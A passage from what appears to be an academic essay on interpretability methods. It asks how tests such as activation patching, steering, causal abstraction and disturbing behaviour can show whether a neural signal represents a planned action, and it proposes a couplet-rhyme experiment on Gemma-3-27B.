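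The reply is correct that a single altered output doesn't settle what a state represents. But if every change in output counts as a change in content, then a state represents whatever it leads to, and the representational reading adds nothing to a description of the dynamics. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing changes that the system often encounters and that don't alter the part of it that reads the state. For a language model, they could ask for a longer second line or insert a clause in the middle. Either would change the steps between the line break and the rhyme but not the model's weights.

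### More than one reader

If the state at the line break represents "night", different processes may use it to choose the last word, to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning), and to answer a question about how the line will end. Changing the state to represent "light" should then change all three results consistently. An initial condition doesn't have to be usable by several processes in this way.

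However, one edit can have several effects without several readers. Suppose we connect one display to B's unit 1 and another to unit 2. Changing the starting state changes both displays, although the system has no common signal that stands for the action. An experiment therefore has to check whether the effects all fit the same action. The readers also have to belong to the system, so a probe doesn't count, and neither does a robot arm that researchers connect to a monkey's cortex. A signal with only one reader can still represent something, as A's stored number arguably does.

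### Does the system correct mismatches?

Suppose a signal specifies "night" and a researcher forces the model to write a few words that lead away from it. If the signal works as a goal, the model, unlike the oscillator, should adjust its later words to return to "night".

To tell the two readings apart, an experiment should disturb the behaviour and leave the signal alone. Many experiments, including the mouse studies of preparatory activity, disturb the signal instead. If the signal recovers, it is stable, but this doesn't distinguish the readings, because the starting state in Kao and colleagues' model is also stable, whether or not it represents a reach.

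Finlayson and colleagues' results support the same point for language models. They inserted artificial vectors, some random and some with the same averages and correlations as real activations. At first, the layers stretched or shrank these vectors unusually. After several more layers, the vectors changed in length much as real activations do, which suggests the model had moved them into more normal regions. A random vector contains no plan, so this kind of recovery is not evidence of a plan.

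A system that represents an action can also fail this test. If we add 1 to A's stored number, A outputs 0 and nothing corrects the error.

| Test | If the signal represents the action | If it is only a starting state | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best explanation | Action variables explain it best | Later activity explains it best | The right variable is missing, or later activity also represents the action |
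| One change | The action changes, with few unrelated effects | The action changes, along with much else | The system undoes the edit or has a backup |
| Different routes | The signal is similar on every route and at every distance | The signal depends on the route or the timing | The chosen routes share the part of the state that matters |
| Changed dynamics | The signal still leads to the same action | The same signal leads to another action | The change may alter the reader, and so the content |
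| Several readers | An edit changes several processes in matching ways | Nothing requires the effects to match | One edit can have many effects, and one reader may be enough |
| Correction | Behaviour returns to the specified action | The disturbance carries forward | Activity can recover without representing anything |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Varying the route and disturbing the behaviour seem the most useful for language models, because researchers can do both by changing the text. The other interventions require editing activations, which has its own problems.

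### Edits outside the normal range

An edited state may be one that the system never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The researchers also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural states in practice.

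An unnatural state does no harm if it differs from natural states only in directions that don't affect later computation. The state is a problem if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then be exactly what the researchers expected, but for the wrong reason.

Steering is especially likely to produce unnatural states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt could produce. But the theorem doesn't show that steered activations are far from natural ones. There are only countably many possible prompts, so their activations take up no volume in the continuous activation space, and a random shift will almost never land exactly on one of them, even if it lands very close.

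Some newer methods are designed to keep edits realistic. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved surface to a model's natural activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the surface gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a model that is meant to move steered activations back towards natural ones while preserving their meaning.

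### Dormant pathways

Many experiments patch only one direction within a vector, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along v from run A into run B gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching along v can mislead. The direction v may combine two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between the runs but have no effect on the output. Activations along the second could change the output but don't differ between the runs. Patching along v uses the difference along the first direction to change the activation along the second, which then changes the output.

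Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

- **H1** equals x, but the output ignores it.
- **H2** is always 0, but the output would count it twice.
- **H3** equals x, and the output counts it once.

With an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, the state is (5, 0, 5). Patching H3 from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between H1 and H2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though H3 hasn't changed. The patch has used the difference in H1 between the two runs to change H2, which is 0 on every normal input.

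Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry information about the order of names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They call this an interpretability illusion and suggest checking whether a direction still works after removing the part that later weights map to zero.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. H3 is clearly the right unit in the example, but removing the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero reduces the patch's effect to 1.8, or 20% of the original. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the check ranks it above the correct one. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as ordinary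 facts about the geometry of activations. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

This check is indeed unreliable, and a patch can reveal what a network is capable of. But to find out whether a model uses a signal for "night", we need to know what it does on normal inputs, and an effect through a normally inactive pathway doesn't show that. In the three-unit network, a better clue that the patch is misleading is that it sets H2 to 2, a value H2 never otherwise has.

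Liu and Chen (2026) developed a check based on this idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between an edited activation and its natural neighbours was little help in identifying these interventions. On a task about pronouns, interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than the others.

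Their own method reruns the model with the edit while keeping every unit after the edit within the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. This detected the planted pathways well (AUC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathways pushed individual units out of range, but was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

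In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task, in which the researchers had excluded the genuine signal. Dormant pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use but common when a search cannot use the genuine signal.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

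Patching an entire vector doesn't require choosing a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends it as a reference for methods that learn which part to patch. If we split a vector into perpendicular parts, then for small changes the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

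On a task about film reviews, patching one learned direction in the last vector of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as patching the entire vector. The training objective had rewarded larger effects without limit. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the whole vector's effect removed most of the excess at this point in the network.

The same comparison would be useful for couplets. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme more often than patching the whole vector did. The two experiments used different prompts, which may explain the gap, but running both on the same prompts would show whether steering exaggerates the signal's normal role. But a match wouldn't prove that a direction is genuine, because in the three-unit network the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching everything.

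### Maps that fit anything

Researchers sometimes make the broader claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this using causal abstraction, they change a variable in the algorithm, change the corresponding part of the network and check whether the outputs agree. This requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

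If the map can be any reversible function, the test rules out almost nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then fit any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs never give the same activations and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it. In practice, the network didn't even have to solve the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible enough map, the models' outputs matched those of a simple algorithm 100% of the time.

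Our two systems show that even very simple maps can be too permissive. At each step t of B's rotation, calculate

z(t) = cos((90 − t)°) x₁(t) − sin((90 − t)°) x₂(t)

This number stays at −1 from the start until it becomes the output at step 90. If we change z at any point along the way, the output changes by the same amount. Under this description, B stores −1 and outputs it on cue, just like A. The map is only a rotation, but the rotation is different at every step. The map also fails if we halve the speed or move the cue, while the description of A still holds after either change.

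Restricting researchers to one linear map doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing. A linear map can join this unit to the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. Patching "woman" into a sentence about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The model normally uses this verb direction, unlike the dormant direction described by Makelov and colleagues. The paper also reports such false features in real models on grammar and addition tasks.

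There are still good reasons to prefer linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained language model. Testing a map on new cases also helps. In the experiment with names, the flexible map did badly on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. For a decoded future action, the new cases should include new routes and timing as well as new prompts, because those changes separate A from B.

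### An experiment on couplets

Gemma-3-27B is a good model for a combined test, because anyone can download it and the signal at its line break affects the rhyme. The following experiment tests whether that signal specifies a word, and it needs no training of probes or transcoders:

1. Find pairs of first lines that have the same last word, such as "tight", and similar subjects, but after which the model usually ends on different words, such as "night" and "light".
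2. Copy the whole vector at the line break, at layer 33, from the "night" run into the "light" run. Do this once, while the model reads the prompt.
3. Supply the beginning of the second line and let the model finish it. Use ten openings that differ in length and wording, including some that lead naturally towards "light".
4. In separate runs, replace the second line with "The next line will end with the word" and record the answer.

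"Night" and "light" rhyme, which rules out a record of the sound alone, as in Maar and colleagues' test with these words. If the line break specifies the word, "night" should become more likely after every opening, whether the line is short or long, and the answer to the direct question should change too. After an opening that leads towards "light", the model should add words that make "night" fit. Researchers could check this by showing an unpatched model only the second line, without its last word, and asking it to fill the gap.

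If the line break is only part of a starting state, the patch should work best when the opening is one the model would have written in the "night" run. After other openings, it should fail or produce unrelated words.

The model might also store "night" and retrieve it only at the end of the line. It would then pass the test with different openings but show no backward planning. This result would still support the representational reading, because the signal would specify a word that the model can reach in many ways.

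The most serious alternative is that the patch transfers a subject, such as darkness or sleep, rather than the word "night". If so, related words should appear throughout the generated line, not only at its end. Researchers could also patch in the line-break activations from other first lines that share the subject but usually lead to a different rhyme. If those patches produce "night" just as often, the signal isn't specific to the word.

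Gemma-3-12B would be a useful comparison because probes can decode the rhyme from its activations at the line break, but patching there has no effect. If the new patch worked equally well in that model, the method would probably be flawed. Liu and Chen's check could then show whether the patch relies on unusual activity in later layers.

The experiment needs many more pairs of prompts than earlier experiments used. Ma and Rui treat each pair as the unit of independence, because 20 samples from one pair are not 20 separate tests. Their 95% interval for the rate at layer 33 was 30 percentage points wide with five pairs, and would be about 7 points wide with 100 pairs that varied as much. Using ten openings per pair and 20 samples per opening would take 20,000 short completions with the patch and as many without it, which is feasible for a small research group.

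### When prediction is enough

Some applications, such as brain-computer interfaces and programs that stop a model's reasoning early, only need to predict what a system will do under conditions like those in which the probe was trained. They can ignore the distinction. At normal speed, the probe for B works as well as the probe for A.

The distinction matters when conditions change. Hakkak Moghadam Torbati's review notes that models of brain activity can do very well in one laboratory and fail with different people or recording equipment. The original probe scores don't show which of our two probes will fail when the rotation slows. If users can collect new examples, they can retrain the probe without needing to know why it works. If they can't, because the new conditions are rare or the first mistake would do serious harm, they need to know more about how the signal leads to the action.

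People who want to change the action also need to know which reading is right. Replacing A's stored number changes the output by the same amount no matter when the cue comes. In B, the edit that works for a cue at step 90 has no effect on the output at step 180.
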